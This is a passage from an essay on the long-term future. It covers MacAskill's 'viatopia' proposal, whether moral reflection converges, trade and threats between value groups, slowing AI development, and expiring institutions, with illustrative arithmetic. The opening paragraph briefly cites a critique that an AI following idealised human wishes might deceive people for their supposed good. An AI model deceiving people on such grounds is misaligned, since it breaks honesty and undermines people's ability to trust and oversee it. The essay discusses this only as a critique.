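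Recent critics object to relying on idealised wishes at all. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that an AI following this procedure would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of a well-meant deception. It would instead require AI to be accurate, honest, competent and bound by predictable rules, whatever anyone's idealised self might want. People can check some of these qualities today, which nobody can do with an extrapolated wish. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on designing AI to help people flourish, doesn't assume that flourishing has a single coherent endpoint to extrapolate.

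### Viatopia

MacAskill's latest proposal, in *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), is to aim for a "viatopia", a stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares this to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career, and to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a route. The conditions he suggests include wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade. He would also keep many futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values.

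In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future, on the scale described in the previous section. Suppose a society has a 60% chance of reaching a future worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of one worth 0.05. It qualifies, because its expected value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. A society certain to stay at 0.2 would not qualify, even if people enjoyed living in it more.

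#### Responses from 2026

In a comment on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. This is a fair challenge, but some conditions for viatopia are easier to agree on than others. Avoiding nuclear war is one of the easier ones, because it helps with nearly every goal. MacAskill also wants debates in which better arguments win, which is harder to agree on because people disagree about which arguments are better almost as much as they disagree about utopia.

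Wei Dai similarly thinks that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that they often adopt moral views to gain status. It seems to him that a solution would require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept.

Another reader, Simon, wondered when aiming for viatopia would lead to different actions than piecemeal reform, since reformers also want wealth, knowledge and safety. The two might differ on MacAskill's question of whether to speed up AI, but he doesn't answer it in his essay. Tristan Katz thought the priority should be delaying superintelligence until people can make it safe, and that any positive vision should include this priority. Charbel Raphael would combine local experiments, a budget for urgent problems and viatopia as a shared aim. He expects the shared aim to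 be the hardest part, because shared values usually come from history rather than design.

Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't discuss concentrated power. MacAskill discusses it in an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026). He favours spreading power widely, partly because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views.

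### Whether reflection leads to agreement

All of these proposals are more promising if people who reflect tend to reach similar conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this assumption in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* and conclude that, even under fairly good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would both come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it.

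People agree about a lot today, partly because health and wealth serve almost any purpose. That agreement may not last once resources are abundant and different theories of well-being start to imply different ideal lives. Someone who cares only about pleasure might then want minds in constant bliss with hardly any desires, while someone who cares about satisfying desires would see little value in such minds.

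Some of the agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who set off from the same spot will be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they take, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

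#### The record of moral progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two possible explanations for the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy, besides societies gradually discovering moral truths. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win wars, or because such values suit an economy that depends on educated workers. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect further moral progress once machines do the work.

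Past progress also depended on people who could protest against their own treatment. Animals can't, and people now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. Future designers might create digital minds that never complain about serving others and so, like the contented settlers, give nobody a reason to reconsider.

#### Better advice and more money

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause many moral disagreements. But people may not want advice that could overturn their values. Politicians, for example, usually choose advisers who share their outlook. And a man might buy his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he would give the money to strangers instead.

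Wealth could make people more generous, since a person who already has every comfort gains little from spending more on themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Future technology might also give people new ways to spend without limit on themselves, such as living for thousands of extra years.

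#### If moral truth exists, and if it doesn't

Their main argument against expecting people to agree on morality applies whether or not there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what people think. If there is one, it may well seem strange or even alien to most people, who might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it because they don't want to change. If there isn't, each person's ideal view depends on where they start and how they choose to reflect, and nothing ensures that these views will match. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of minds can have them.

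*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) also rejects what it calls the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people would agree on one ethics under ideal conditions. It argues that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. Societies hold together anyway because courts, negotiations and customs let people who disagree live together. Leibo and colleagues therefore want AI to follow the norms of different communities and help manage conflict, instead of looking for humanity's true values.

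This is good evidence about people as they are, but weaker evidence about people who could reflect for thousands of years with superintelligent help, since nobody has observed any. The case against expecting agreement also matters most if only a very precise moral view can produce a great future. On an easygoing view, people could disagree about a great deal and still do well.

### Trading instead of agreeing

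MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant, free society in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted.

Groups can also share the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise. Suppose that if they separated, each group would control half the resources and place no value on what the other did with its half. Each would then get 50% of what it wanted, so a shared society that achieved 80% of what each wanted would be much better for both.

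Trade works less well when both groups want as much as possible of something very specific. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods have little to offer each other, and either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist. A long reflection could improve people's judgement but also make a bargain harder to reach. People with modest wants are easy to satisfy now, but once they are extremely rich, their remaining wants may be for more and more resources.

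#### Threats

Bargaining also allows extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Bob is worse off whether he gives in or refuses.

Even a few threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value, because on many moral views bad things count for more than good ones. Suppose 2% of all resources go into carrying out threats, and each unit of harm cancels 30 units of good. Even if everyone used the other 98% perfectly, the future would score only 0.98 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.38 out of 1. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem in depth and aren't sure that a legal system to prevent such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

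#### Five to ten per cent

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments for trade and compromise, then settled on 5–10% after further analysis. This is a personal judgement about an average, not a 5–10% chance of a great future and otherwise nothing of value. He defines a viatopia as requiring at least 50%, so present society is very far from being one.

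In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread* with Moorhouse, one reader drew a different lesson from this pessimism. If people who aim for the best future will probably miss it, they might do better to improve society's ability to move toward better conditions, and accept that the result may be merely very good. The reader compared this to improving a ship instead of aiming for one small island. Replying to someone else, Moorhouse wrote that a future that achieves a tiny fraction of what is possible could still contain far more joy and freedom than all of history so far.

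Someone convinced that others will never share their values might decide to seize power instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that, in a world without agreement, a person who starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold might raise the future's value by about a millionth of what is possible. If broad agreement is possible, they think a lifetime's work on humanity's survival or on better decisions could achieve more than that. The figures are guesses, but they show that pessimism about agreement is a poor reason to seize power unless the person is likely to get an enormous amount of it.

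### Stopping others from closing the options

Keeping the future open takes power, because it means stopping people who want to decide it early, or persuading them to wait. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests delaying the settlement of space, making it harder for leaders to use AI to seize power, and slowing AI development when it becomes extremely fast. Competition makes slowing AI development difficult. If either the United States or China slows down, the other may see a chance to get ahead.

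MacAskill gives some reasons for hope. Leaders of both countries would probably dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since it could cause them to lose their positions. If either country broke an agreement, the other would probably find out and could respond. And the gains from superintelligence could be so large that a guaranteed 80% share would be much better than an 80% chance of everything. But this last reason depends on the leaders mainly wanting wealth. Power is harder to divide, and a government that expects its rival to dominate the world may prefer the gamble.

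The safest way to slow down might be for one country to get far enough ahead that it could wait without being overtaken. That would also give it the power to settle the future alone. In Wiblin's interview, MacAskill says he would prefer a coalition of democracies to a project run by the United States alone, because several countries are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The real figure would be higher, because the same technology would put all five at risk.

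People who want a pause also disagree about when to have it. In the discussion with Moorhouse, one reader wanted to pause AI immediately, before people lose the chance to influence its early development. Someone replied that a pause in two years might be up to ten times as useful, because more capable AI could help solve the problems. In the example of plans A and B, waiting would mean delaying the trial to make it more accurate, which is worthwhile only if the risk from rivals stays low in the meantime.

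### When the procedure is the mistake

In the interview, MacAskill compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention, which established a way of making decisions that left room for experiment. The comparison also shows the limits of the approach. The procedure lasted and could be amended, but many of the leading founders came to despair of what the country did with it.

A procedure can also become permanent. MacAskill's conditions for viatopia include institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but that stability would protect badly designed institutions too. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this by letting the AI's procedure replace itself. But if the AI started with a wrong definition of people's wishes, it would use that definition to decide whether anything needed replacing.

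Forethought suggests making new laws and institutions explicitly temporary. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, an international effort to build a satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the terms weren't final. Negotiations for a permanent agreement started five years later and took another four.

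Expiry dates work well if later people have even a slight ability to tell good laws from bad ones. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of renewing a good law and a 90% chance of renewing a bad one. After fifty renewals, or 950 years under Jefferson's rule, the good law has a 61% chance of surviving and the bad one about 0.5%. If people are equally likely to renew both, as the contented settlers might be, the expiry date makes no difference to which law lasts. A society that wants its descendants to correct its mistakes therefore has to preserve their ability to be dissatisfied as well as their right to vote.

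Trials have a similar weakness, because a few decades are too short to reveal effects that take centuries. Suppose that in half of cases, the difference between plans A and B would appear only after the trial ended, and that in those cases the trial would do no better than a coin toss. If nobody can tell in advance which cases these are, the trial's accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%. Waiting is then worth 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.5625, less than choosing A immediately, even if no rival interferes. A longer trial might reveal more, but the first generation would not live to see the result, and the people judging the plan would have grown up under it.
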